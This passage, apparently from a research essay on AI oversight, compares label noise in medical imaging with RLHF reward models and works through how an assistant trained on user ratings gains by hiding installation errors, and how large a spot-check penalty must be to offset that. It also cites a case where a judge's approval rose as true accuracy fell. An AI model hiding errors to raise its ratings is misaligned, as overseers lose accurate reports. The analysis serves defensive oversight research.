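The medical cases are worth learning from mainly because part of RLHF is the same kind of training. A reward model learns from a fixed collection of human choices, just as an image model learns from a fixed archive of reports, and the formulas for label noise and for averaging over hidden information apply to both. The medical errors also arose in real work, whereas most oversight experiments create the gap between supervisor and model artificially, by hiding a story or using a smaller model. The medical cases also show how misleading it is to test a model against labels from the same source as its training labels. This problem was more extreme in the mathematics experiment, where the judge's approval rose as the true accuracy fell.

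The objection is that the reward model is only the first stage. Once a system trains against it, or against a live judge, the system's own behavior determines which cases the supervisor gets wrong. Burns and colleagues also left this second stage out of their experiments. The objection seems decisive for the second stage but not the first. Report-trained models can help predict which mistakes a reward model will inherit, but they provide little evidence about what happens when another model exploits those mistakes.

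Advice that is right for a fixed archive can backfire in the second stage. The RF-Pose researchers were right to leave out scenes that the camera could not see, instead of labeling them as empty. Suppose the user in the installation example likewise declines to rate silent logs, and training discards those cases. The average rating is still 1 with normal logging, but it is 6 with hidden errors because only the successes remain. The incentive to hide errors is therefore much stronger than before.

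Spot checks also have to change. A few hundred image labels are enough to estimate how often reports miss an enlarged heart, and the estimate stays valid as long as the hospital's reporting habits don't change. An assistant in training can change its habits in response to the ratings, so the checks have to continue, and the assistant has to be penalized when a check finds a hidden error. If someone inspects a random tenth of the installations and the user rates the silent logs as in the table, the penalty for being caught trying to hide errors has to exceed 13, more than twice the value of a successful installation.
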